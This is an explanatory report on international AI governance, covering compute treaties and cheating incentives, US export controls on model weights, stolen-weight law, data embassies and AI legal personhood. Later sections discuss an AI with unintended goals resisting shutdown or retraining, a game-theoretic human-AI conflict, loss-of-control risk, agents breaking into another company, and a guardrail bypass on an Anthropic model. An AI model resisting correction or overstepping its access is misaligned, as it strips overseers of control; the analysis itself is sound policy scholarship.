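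Nuclear history suggests that an international AI agency would take years to become effective. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which started work in 1957. At first, its inspectors could visit only the sites and materials that states had placed under its control. Inspections covering all of a country's nuclear material came after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970. An AI agency that took as long to get full powers would probably be too late to control the first models that worry its supporters.

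A more limited idea is for states to agree on "red lines", which are uses and behaviours that would be prohibited for all AI systems. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, asked governments to reach such an agreement by the end of 2026. A month before that deadline, the agreement between the United States and China still covered only talks and warnings.

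At Bletchley Park in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The United States and China both supported the New Delhi declaration in 2026, but its commitments were voluntary. Switzerland is due to host the next global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Summits usually adopt texts that diplomats have already negotiated, so Geneva could produce a compute treaty only if the main governments started drafting one soon. It could more easily produce a shared definition of a serious AI incident, which the new US-China channel needs anyway.

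### What developers can do without a treaty

Some AI company leaders have called for international control. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, which would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute. They also suggested that governments could agree to limit how fast frontier AI improves each year. Both ideas would need an agreement between states, because a company has no authority to inspect or restrict its foreign competitors.

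Altman and Brockman made new proposals on 30 November 2026, as did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Whether such a proposal needs a treaty depends on whom it would bind. A company needs no one's permission to let outside evaluators into its offices, protect its weights better or delay a model. American companies that want to slow down together may need their government's approval, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product. Congress could also require all of them to slow down. Only a measure that also binds Chinese companies needs China's agreement.

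Companies could therefore begin at once, but a company that delays a model for six months on its own may lose customers to a rival that does not. If all American companies delay together, they may lose part of their lead over Chinese ones. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale, and simple arithmetic shows when they could solve it.

### When it pays to cheat

Suppose that a state has signed a compute agreement and is considering a secret training run. It gains *G* if nobody finds out and loses *L* if somebody does, compared with keeping its promise. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating brings it on average

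(1 − p) × G − p × L

Compliance pays when this is negative, which means when

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If a state would gain 1 by cheating undetected and lose 4 if caught, it would expect a net loss once the chance of detection exceeds 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Inspectors could miss most secret projects and cheating would still not be worth the risk. If a project took three years, they would need only about a 7% chance of finding it each year.

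The answer changes if the state expects the secret run to give it decisive superiority, meaning so large a military or economic lead that no rival could resist it. Suppose this raises the gain to 100 while the loss stays at 4. The threshold is then

100 ÷ 104 ≈ 96%

Over three years, inspectors would need a 66% chance of detection each year. Even drawing 150 chips from a registry, as in the earlier example, gives only a 95% chance of detection, and only if the state has moved 2% of its registered chips. A treaty could also raise the penalty, but the loss would have to be 400 to bring the threshold back to 20%, and it is hard to think of a sanction that large. A state close to decisive superiority might not fear sanctions at all, and detection helps only if it comes in time to stop the project.

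Bessent seems to place a very high value on winning the AI race. He warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won it (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

#### Mistrust

A state may also cheat because it is afraid. Suppose it has no wish to dominate anyone and would gain only 1 from a secret run. But it believes there is a 50% chance that its rival is cheating, and it would lose 100 if the rival won while it kept its own promise. If a secret run of its own would protect it from that loss, the run is worth 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51, and the threshold becomes

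51 ÷ (51 + 4) ≈ 93%

This is almost as high as it is for the state that wants to dominate. Two governments that would both prefer a pause could therefore both break it because each suspects the other.

Verification makes a state more likely to be caught if it cheats, and gives it better reason to trust its rival. If good inspections reduced the suspected chance of cheating from 50% to 1%, the secret run would be worth only 2, and the threshold would fall to 33%. Better information about a rival could therefore matter as much as heavier penalties.

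#### The danger to the cheater

So far, the calculation assumes that the winner could control what it built. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of losing control of the system, and that this would cost the state 1,000. The average gain from an undetected run is then

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

The state would lose by cheating even if nobody could catch it. But if it put the chance of losing control at 5%, the gain would be 45 and the threshold 92%. With these numbers, a fairly small change in a government's beliefs about alignment matters more than any improvement in inspections.

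A state that expects its rival to build the system anyway cannot avoid the danger by holding back, so it might prefer to build it first and hope to be more careful than its rival. Fear of losing control therefore makes an agreement easier only if both governments have that fear and each knows the other does.

These numbers are invented, and no cabinet decides this way. But the model shows why people who agree about inspection technology can still disagree about whether a treaty is possible. Some see AI as a valuable industry in which a rival's cheating would be tolerable, so modest checks would be enough. Others expect the winner to take everything, and they would find hardly any checks good enough unless they thought that what the winner gets is too dangerous to want.

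### Whether incidents could change governments' minds

The case that an agreement is out of reach rests mainly on what the American and Chinese governments are doing. Trump rejects international regulation and wants to keep the American lead. China objects to the export controls and is trying to build its own chips. Bessent noted that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, which he attributed to this effort. Some obstacles in Washington would also outlast Trump. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify compliance.

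People who think an agreement is becoming more likely can point to how quickly the subject has risen on the political agenda. The September agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The public also seems to favour caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. However, respondents give up nothing by saying this in a survey, and support might fall if voters thought China was pulling ahead.

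Nuclear arms control sped up after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and that August they and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect by making the danger of losing control of AI more believable to governments.

An AI-enabled cyberattack could also increase mistrust and make the race seem more urgent if it looks like the work of a hostile state. Bessent cites cyberattacks that use "dangerous" Chinese models as a reason for American companies to stay ahead. But if an attack looks like an AI system acting against its own developer's wishes, both governments have reason to worry about their own systems too. The incident channel could therefore matter more than its vague description suggests, because it would help them tell which kind of attack they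 faced.

The 1963 test ban also shows what a first agreement on compute might look like. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side believed it could detect from outside. It left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. A first compute agreement could likewise cover only what satellites can see, perhaps by requiring notice of training runs in data centres above 10 megawatts. It would miss small hidden sites and would not slow anyone down, but neither government would have to admit foreign inspectors.

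## Model weights abroad: controlled goods, property and protected data

No treaty limits who may hold an advanced model, so what happens when one crosses a border depends mostly on national law. Suppose an American developer copies the weights of a closed model from Virginia to a data centre in Riyadh. US export officials may regard the weights as a controlled good, the developer's lawyers will call them a trade secret, and a European privacy regulator may find personal data in them. Saudi law determines whether the police in Riyadh may seize the servers. Under all these laws, the model is a thing in which companies, states and individuals can have rights.

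### The US control on closed weights

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave model weights their own entry on the US control list, 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Developers had to count operations from later training, such as fine-tuning, but not from preparing the data. The hypothetical model with 400 billion weights took about a third of that many operations, so it would have needed no licence. GPT-6 Astra would have been at about twelve times the threshold, if the estimate based on Fithian's chip count is right.

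The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that even one leak could do extreme damage, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's full abilities permanently, remove its safeguards and pass on copies using ordinary computers. BIS therefore planned to presume denial of licences for most countries and approval for the United States' 18 closest allies. Companies based in the United States or those allied countries could keep weights in most other places without a licence if they met security conditions. For example, Microsoft could have stored a model's weights in Johor, Malaysia, but a Malaysian company would have had little chance of getting a licence to receive them.

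The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology. If Mistral had trained a large enough closed model in France on Nvidia's chips, it would have needed a US licence to send the weights to an Indian company, and BIS would probably have refused.

Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none above the threshold and thought their benefits outweighed their risks for the moment. A developer could also fine-tune an open model with up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or more as the best open models grew, without bringing it under the control.

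Another exemption covered closed models that were no more powerful than the best open one, since there would be no reason to steal them. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as open models improved. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026 US government evaluators found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, about as good as an American model released six months earlier. With a six-month gap, BIS would have controlled a new closed model for only about half a year, so the rule could have delayed the spread of the best models but not prevented it.

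It did neither, because the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it. The control on weights stayed in the regulations, and National Law Review warned in July 2026 that officials could revive it without notice. The November 2026 rule deleted both the control and the provision on weights trained abroad, as Holland & Knight explain.

### What still restricts a transfer

The US government can restrict foreign access to a model that is not on the control list. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. The letter covered Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied to any foreigner anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon got around Fable's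 guardrails. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department let selected partners use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Neither side explained what Anthropic had changed in Fable.

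Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a power to require a licence when goods might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Mondaq considers it new for the department to treat a whole model as a controlled item, or to treat access to it as an export.

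Access is the harder of the two to defend as an export. The weights stayed on the company's servers, and BIS had long advised that renting out compute is not an export. Even the Diffusion Rule had placed no new limits on using a model through an app. Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. If that exchange counts as an export, the US government can cut off a foreign hospital's or ministry's access even though only text crosses the border. President Macron complained about this power at a G7 summit lunch that month with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

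The dispute ended after 18 days, too soon for a court to settle the question. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the department lifted the controls only for those two models, so any developer could receive a similar letter about its next one.

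Under older US export rules, which still apply, unpublished weights probably count as software or technology, so a company would need a licence to send them to Iran or to most firms on the Entity List. Some chip licences also restrict weights. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a seller applying to export H200s to a cloud company in China must verify that the company will not pass on weights trained on those chips to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. A model's answers can also be controlled technology, for example if they contain restricted details about a weapon. US export law generally stops covering weights once a developer has published them for anyone to download.

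### Chinese open-weight models in the United States

American policymakers have also discussed restricting models entering the country. Singh traces this discussion to July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3. National Law Review reports that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. Chinese models handle about 61% of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models. That figure overstates their overall market share, because large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

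One anonymous source at a Chinese AI laboratory told Nikkei Asia they feared that American lawmakers could make it illegal to download and deploy Chinese models. Singh mentions no bill that would do this. Nvidia has signed open letters against restrictions, but it has a commercial interest because American businesses that run Chinese models still need chips.

Export controls would do little about Moonshot's K3, because its weights come from China and are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The US Commerce Department has a separate power to ban foreign technology that endangers national security, which it used in June 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus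 software in the United States. But Kaspersky's software depended on continuing updates from the company, whereas anyone who has downloaded K3 can run it without Moonshot.

A ban on K3 would therefore have to target American users or the cloud companies that serve them. The cloud companies are the easier target, because few users own the ten or more H100s that a large model needs. A ban aimed at them would stop most commercial use, but it wouldn't affect organisations with their own servers.

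Export controls on model weights could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting weights is weaker, because people can't read ideas in a table of 400 billion numbers. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. American courts usually require systems for licensing speech to have clear criteria, quick decisions and a right to appeal to a judge.

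### Recovering stolen weights

Suppose an engineer copies a closed model in Virginia and sells copies to companies in Frankfurt and Shenzhen. Since the owner still has the original, it needs the buyers to delete every copy and stop using the model, not just return what they bought.

The law of theft is a poor fit for the copying of model weights. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), an English court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it, because information was not property that could be stolen. Trade-secret law works better. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement obliges members to protect information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Closed weights on a well-guarded server should easily qualify.

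In Frankfurt, the owner could rely on the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, which lets a court order the company to destroy or hand over electronic files containing the secret. China's written rules are similar. In 2020 the Supreme People's Court told lower courts they should generally grant an owner's request to have the material returned or destroyed and the secret information deleted.

The owner could also sue both buyers in the United States. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers conduct abroad if someone did something in the United States that furthered the theft, and here the engineer copied the file in Virginia. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied the law to Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Hytera had hired engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office, and they brought thousands of confidential files with them. The court let Motorola claim damages for Hytera's sales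 around the world because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade fairs.

An American judge cannot send officers to enforce an order at a data centre in Shenzhen. The main treaty on enforcing foreign judgments, the 2019 Hague Convention, excludes intellectual property, and neither the United States nor China is a party to it. An American order works best against a company with sales or assets in the United States. Otherwise the owner of the weights has to sue where the copy is held and persuade a local court to examine the defendant's secret files. If a foreign intelligence agency has the weights, that country's courts are unlikely to help, and state immunity normally stops courts elsewhere from seizing the agency's property.

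#### Where trade-secret protection runs out

Under the EU directive, a court can let a company that bought stolen weights keep them and pay compensation if it neither knew nor should have known about the theft and deleting them would harm it disproportionately.

Protection can also end if the thief publishes the weights, because a file that anyone can download is no longer secret. The owner can still sue the thief, but is unlikely to succeed against the thousands of other people who may have copies.

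A competitor may not need a model's weights to reproduce some of its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, with different weights, on the answers of an existing one. Trade-secret law usually allows people to reverse-engineer a product they obtained lawfully. The owner may therefore have to rely on its terms of service, which bind only its customers and are hard to enforce against a foreign company that used false accounts.

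#### Whether anyone holds the copyright

Copyright survives publication, so it would help protect weights that are no longer secret. But American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture made by an AI system. Developers could argue that their choices of model design and training data are creative enough, but a thief takes the weights themselves, which an algorithm calculates.

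British law protects some computer-generated works and gives the copyright to whoever made the necessary arrangements. The same model weights might therefore have a copyright owner in the UK but not in the United States. The EU also protects databases that took a substantial investment, but the European Court of Justice held in 2004 that investment in creating data, as opposed to collecting it, does not count. Training creates weights, so this right probably does not cover them.

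In March 2023, after somebody leaked the weights of its first LLaMA model, Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a code-sharing site. GitHub took down a tool for downloading the weights, but people went on sharing them through peer-to-peer networks. No court decided whether Meta had a copyright in the weights.

### Claims by people whose work or data is in the model

Copyright holders may object when a model enters a country. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over an image model trained abroad. Getty argued that bringing the model's weights into Britain amounted to importing illegal copies of its photographs. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that an intangible file could be an illegal copy, but found that the weights were not one because they did not store the photographs. A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI, finding that its models had memorised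 song lyrics and that this was itself a form of copying. If both rulings stand, a model that may lawfully enter Britain could infringe copyright in Germany.

Privacy law also depends on what weights contain. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if anyone is very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it. If the model is not anonymous, a company that sends the weights outside the EU must follow the rules for transferring personal data, and a regulator can order the company to delete the model if it was trained unlawfully. Hamburg's regulator had argued a few months earlier that language models do not store personal data. The board's approach seems more sensible, because models differ in how much they memorise and tests can show how much.

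### Data embassies

A government that keeps data abroad worries instead that the host country's police or courts might take the servers. A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that the host state agrees not to enter or seize.

Estonia set up the first data embassy. It had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and wanted its most important registers to survive an attack or an invasion. Under a treaty it signed with Luxembourg in June 2017, it keeps copies of them in a Luxembourg data centre. Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's approval to enter its part of the centre, and nobody may search or confiscate the equipment there.

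Estonia needed a new treaty because the rules for ordinary embassies did not clearly cover a server room. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects buildings used for a diplomatic mission, but a server room holding land records does not represent Estonia or negotiate for it. The convention also protects a mission's archives wherever they are, but a national population register is hard to describe as a mission's archive.

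Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar to many countries and to companies. In April 2025, its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would create three types of hub. In a "private" hub, a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use. In an "extended" hub, a company would run one under a foreign country's law. In a "virtual" hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would store customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had approved. The draft would protect servers in these hubs only once enacted, and the government does not appear to have enacted it since the public consultation closed on 14 May 2025.

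| | Ordinary embassy | Estonia's data embassy | Saudi draft law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Vienna Convention of 1961 | Treaty with Luxembourg | Saudi law, plus agreements with foreign states for private and extended hubs |
| What it protects | Premises and archives of the mission | Estonian government data and systems | Data of foreign governments or of companies' customers |
| Who can let the host's police in | The head of the mission | Estonia | In a private hub, the foreign government; otherwise it depends on the agreement or the foreign law |

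The virtual hub would offer the weakest protection, because it would rest mainly on a Saudi law that the government could change. Bahrain has had a similar law since 2018, which allows foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centres to remain subject to the law and courts of the customer's country.

A data embassy could shield a model from courts and inspectors in the host country. Suppose Saudi Arabia enacted the law, France agreed on a private hub in Riyadh with the same protection as Estonia's data embassy, and the French government ran a Mistral model there. If a Saudi company won a lawsuit against Mistral, bailiffs could not take the servers. A rival that accused Mistral of stealing the weights could not get a Saudi court to search the servers, and would probably have to sue in France. Inspectors checking compliance with a compute agreement could not enter the hub on Saudi consent alone.

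However, the shield would not supply any compute. France would need US licences to bring advanced chips to Riyadh, and the Saudi draft could not oblige Nvidia to replace them when they failed.

The model itself would not hold this protection. The French government could invite the Saudi police in or delete the weights, and a French court could order their deletion. In an extended hub, the company that ran the data centre could switch the model off at any time. Ecuador's embassy in London kept British police away from Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, for almost seven years, until the ambassador invited them in to arrest him in April 2019. Assange had sued Ecuador in 2018 over his treatment there, but a model in a data embassy could not sue anyone.

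## Whether an AI system could be a person in international law

Julian Assange could sue Ecuador because the law treats him as a person. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), the law treats AI systems as things everywhere that lawmakers or courts have ruled on the matter. Saudi Arabia made an apparent exception in 2017 when it declared a robot named Sophia a citizen, but it is unclear whether this had any legal effect.

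A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties, including non-human entities such as companies and states.

### Who holds rights in international law

States have the widest range of rights in international law, and they make most of its rules. In 1949 the International Court of Justice considered whether the UN could hold rights too, after a militant group killed the UN's mediator, Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem and the UN sought compensation. The Court advised that the UN could claim compensation in its own name, even from a state that was not a member, because governments had given the UN tasks it could not carry out without legal personality. It added that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike or have the same rights.

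Individuals have rights under human rights treaties and can face trial for war crimes. Companies have rights for a few purposes. For example, many investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against its host state before arbitrators. States could also make an AI system a legal person by treaty, though there is no sign that any government wants to.

Companies are the closest precedent, because they are not human and routinely operate in several countries. The leading case on their nationality concerns Barcelona Traction, which supplied electricity in Catalonia but was incorporated in Toronto. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim in 1970, holding that only Canada could claim for harm done to the company, because it had been formed under Canadian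 law and had its registered office in Canada. But Canada had stopped pressing the case years earlier, and the company could not force it to continue.

The European Convention on Human Rights goes further by letting companies bring claims themselves. The Russian oil company Yukos complained to the European Court of Human Rights about enormous tax penalties. Russia dissolved Yukos in 2007, but the Court continued the case because otherwise a government could escape a claim by abolishing the company that made it. In 2014 the Court ordered Russia to pay the former shareholders about €1.9 billion, but Russia refused. By contrast, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2016 that companies generally have no rights under the American Convention, which defines a person as a human being.

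A non-human can therefore have rights in several countries, but which rights it has depends on the treaty.

### Fictional personhood and legal identity

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. The first is a fictional person, such as a company, which the law creates. It is real, but it consists of rights and duties that connect existing people, such as directors and shareholders. The second is a human being, who exists independently of the law and whom the law only recognises. International lawyers call this recognition legal identity, and people normally receive it through birth registration.

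Rivers with legal personality belong to the first kind. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River this status in 2017, and representatives of the Māori and the government act for it. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person is really these representatives, not the water.

The two kinds of personhood would have very different consequences for an AI system:

| | Object | Fictional personhood | Legal identity |
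|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar example | A car or a dog | A company | A human being |
| Who could own property and sue | Only the system's owner | A company set up for the system | The system itself |
| Can a legislature take the status away? | There is none to take | Yes | Only within narrow limits |
| Protection from deletion or forced work | At most, rules like those on animal cruelty | None for the system itself | Yes, with exceptions |
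| Who pays for harm | The developer, owner or user | The company, and sometimes the people behind it | The system, and possibly its developer too |

A company's legal personhood would do little for the AI system itself. Alexander and colleagues compare the arrangement to a grandfather's art supply business. The grandfather can control the business because he is already a legal person, and he remains one if a court dissolves it. An AI system that the law still treated as an object would have no legal right to control "its" company. The company's own rights would last only as long as legislators found them useful, and would not include freedom from slavery.

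One tentative proposal is to give legal identity to some future AI systems, but not to today's chatbots. The argument for it is that a legal system should not contradict itself, and that treating very humanlike machines as things would force it to. This argument is not based on the systems being conscious or deserving rights.

If a country let people marry companion robots but still classed the robots as objects, legislators would need exceptions throughout family, tax and inheritance law, because an object cannot consent to a marriage, pay tax or sign a child's school form. Slavery caused similar contradictions. Roman slaves did business for their masters, but under early Roman law nobody could sue them. The US Constitution counted enslaved people as three-fifths of a person when it allotted seats in Congress, while state laws treated them as property.

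The argument has a gap, because a law that bars all machines from marrying, owning property or inheriting would also be coherent. Alexander and colleagues reply that a ban on marriage might not last if many people wanted to marry robots and the robots seemed capable of love, but this is a prediction about public opinion. Their comparison with slavery also works only if robots resemble people in the ways that make slavery wrong, which brings back the moral question they wanted to avoid.

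Legal identity would also be difficult to put into practice. Officials could issue an "existence certificate" instead of a birth certificate, but they would first need criteria for which systems qualify and a way to test for them. Alexander and colleagues accept that states might have to limit AI systems' basic rights to protect humanity, and think that operators could pause a system without violating its right to exist. A human being whom officials could suspend indefinitely, however, would not have a right to liberty. These exceptions make the proposal safer but remove much of what distinguishes legal identity from a company's status.

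### Rights as a way to prevent conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that advanced AI systems be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They think these rights would make a violent conflict with humans less likely.

They are concerned with systems that can carry out long-term plans and have goals that people did not intend. The company that owned such a system would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein describe the situation with invented payoffs:

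| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to destroy it.

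A right not to be deleted might not help either. Humans could still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it better. The AI would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans would agree only if they kept more than 3,000. Such a deal is possible when a one-sided attack yields 5,000. If it yields only 3,999, giving the AI 1,000 leaves humans with 2,999, and the deal fails. The AI might also doubt that humans would keep respecting a right that only burdened them.

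Salib and Goldstein argue that contracts could give an AI a reason not to attack humans, because both sides gain from them. An AI could develop a vaccine in return for computing time. If each exchange has a payoff of 3 for each side, 1,667 exchanges bring each side 5,001, which is more than the AI would gain from a successful attack. Courts could enforce these small deals, whereas no court would be left to enforce a promise not to wipe out humanity if the AI broke it. The argument does not require the AI to be conscious, only to respond to incentives, as companies do.

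The calculation assumes that trade goes on long enough. Suppose that after each exchange there is a small chance *r* that trade will end. Trade is then worth on average

3 ÷ r

which is more than 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, this adds up to about a 20% chance each year. A side that thought trade was more likely to end than that would still do better by attacking a peaceful partner.

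Mutual attack also remains possible in the version of the game with contracts. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by trading. If long-run trade is worth 6,000, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. Contract rights would therefore make peace possible, but each side would still have to trust the other to trade.

Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI might hire people even if it were better than them at everything, because it could then spend its own time on more valuable work, a principle economists call comparative advantage. This principle does not guarantee wages high enough to live on, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan fails if human labour loses all its value to AI. People could also sell computing power, since they own all the chips today, but only until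 the AI had bought enough of its own. An AI with money could also rent chips like any other customer, so a compute agreement would have to cover AI customers too.

### Liability, consciousness and control

Developers could use AI personhood to avoid paying for harm. If a model with no money of its own caused €10 million of damage and were the only defendant, the victim would get nothing. In 2017, however, the European Parliament suggested making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" so that victims would have somebody to sue when no human was clearly at fault. The next year, 285 experts and politicians objected in an open letter, arguing among other things that machines lack the self-awareness and moral agency of persons.

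Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, tries to solve the liability problem by having the AI act through an operating company with a limited purpose, while a holding company under human control would bear the ultimate liability. Brensing, who campaigns for AI rights, is preparing a pilot with EU limited companies. The arrangement would protect victims, but compulsory insurance would do so just as well. The AI would have no more independence than any other subsidiary, and developers can already set up subsidiaries.

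Another objection is that nobody knows which AI systems, if any, are conscious. Scientists disagree about what produces consciousness, and philosophers disagree about whether it is enough to make a being's interests count morally. It would be a serious wrong to deny rights to a system that can suffer, but granting rights to a system that cannot suffer would burden people without benefiting anyone. Brensing, like Salib and Goldstein, avoids the question by separating legal capacity from moral status. Alexander and colleagues are more optimistic about answering it. They think there is near consensus that a being which is sentient and can act on moral reasons is a person, and that an AI system meeting the criteria of most leading theories of consciousness would probably be conscious.

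Rights could also make a dangerous system harder to stop. If a company's agents broke into another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the developer would want to stop them within minutes. If the agents had legal identity, somebody might ask a court to forbid the shutdown. Alexander and colleagues answer that judges regularly weigh one person's rights against another's safety, and that an AI that trusted the courts might be more willing to accept a recall. These answers help little if the system is hostile and has to be stopped quickly. A law granting AI systems rights would at least have to allow an immediate pause, with the court hearing afterwards.

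Companies run by AI raise some of the same concerns. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that US law may already allow them, because the rules for forming a limited liability company do not expressly require a human to run it. Brensing reports that Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, replied that such companies could evade responsibility, help criminals and weaken democratic control. LoPucki wanted legislators to close the gap. Making companies disclose their human owners would help, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a 2021 law that required this.

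Salib and Goldstein see property as a way to control AI, since a fine can deter an AI only if it has something to lose. However, a wealthy AI could hire lawyers and other people to work against its developer.

### Counting copies

Officials can count people because each person has one body, but the number of running copies of a model can change by the hour. If each copy of the hypothetical model with 400 billion weights uses ten H100s, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could run up to 10,000 copies in the morning and none in the evening.

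If each running copy were a person, the operator would create thousands of people by starting servers and end their lives by stopping the servers. If each also had a vote, a company could win an election by renting more chips. A copy that had signed a contract might no longer exist when payment was due.

All copies with the same weights could instead count as one person, with one bank account and shared debts. But then a criminal who ran a stolen copy could bankrupt all the others. The developer could also change the weights slightly and claim the result was a new person who owed nothing. Alexander and colleagues raise the same problem with updates, and ask whose debts would survive if somebody merged two systems. They note that even a single copy can run on servers in several countries.

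Fictional personhood handles this better. Legislators could let an operator register a company and list the copies that may act for it, much as a firm authorises employees to sign contracts. Anyone can form a thousand companies too, but this does little harm because companies do not vote. Such an arrangement might be enough for Salib and Goldstein's purposes, since a party to a contract needs assets but does not have to be a single mind. But a fine would deter the copies only if they cared about the company's money.

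### US state laws against AI personhood

At least three American states had barred AI personhood by the end of 2024. Idaho's 2022 law provides that artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, land, bodies of water, plants or animals. Other states may have followed since, because legislators elsewhere have introduced similar bills. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company.

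Idaho's law bars only granting personhood to an AI system, while Utah's also bars recognizing it, so Utah's law covers a system that has already become a person elsewhere. The three laws do not clearly prevent an AI system from running a company, because the company would be the legal person. Ohio's bill would prevent this. Congress could override all these laws with a federal statute, but it has not passed one on AI personhood.

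### When states disagree

Patent offices have reached different results on the narrower question of whether an AI system can be named as an inventor. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents in many countries and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. Authorities in the United States, Britain, Australia and Switzerland, as well as the European Patent Office, refused because an inventor must be human. South Africa, which does not examine whether an application meets the legal requirements for an invention, granted a patent in 2021, but it belongs to Thaler and gives DABUS no rights.

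A company usually keeps its legal personality when it does business abroad, but there have been exceptions. Überseering, a Dutch company, tried to sue a German builder over defective work. German courts decided that the company had moved its headquarters to Germany when two Germans bought its shares, and that it could not sue because it had not been formed under German law. It was therefore a legal person in the Netherlands but not in Germany, until the European Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that Germany had to recognise it as one.

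Marriages are more often disputed. Most states recognise a marriage that was valid where the couple married, unless it violates their basic public policy. A foreign status can also count for one purpose and not for others. In 2018 the European Court of Justice considered the case of a Romanian man who had married an American man in Brussels. It held that Romania had to treat them as married when deciding whether the American could live there, but did not have to introduce same-sex marriage itself.

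Courts would probably treat an AI system's legal identity more like a disputed marriage than like a company, and many could refuse to recognise it on grounds of public policy. Utah's law would require its courts to refuse. Giving the system a nationality would not guarantee recognition. In *Nottebohm* (1955), the International Court of Justice held that Guatemala did not have to accept the Liechtenstein nationality of a man who had almost no ties to Liechtenstein. An AI system that acted through an ordinary company would have less trouble abroad, although the company would not protect it from deletion.

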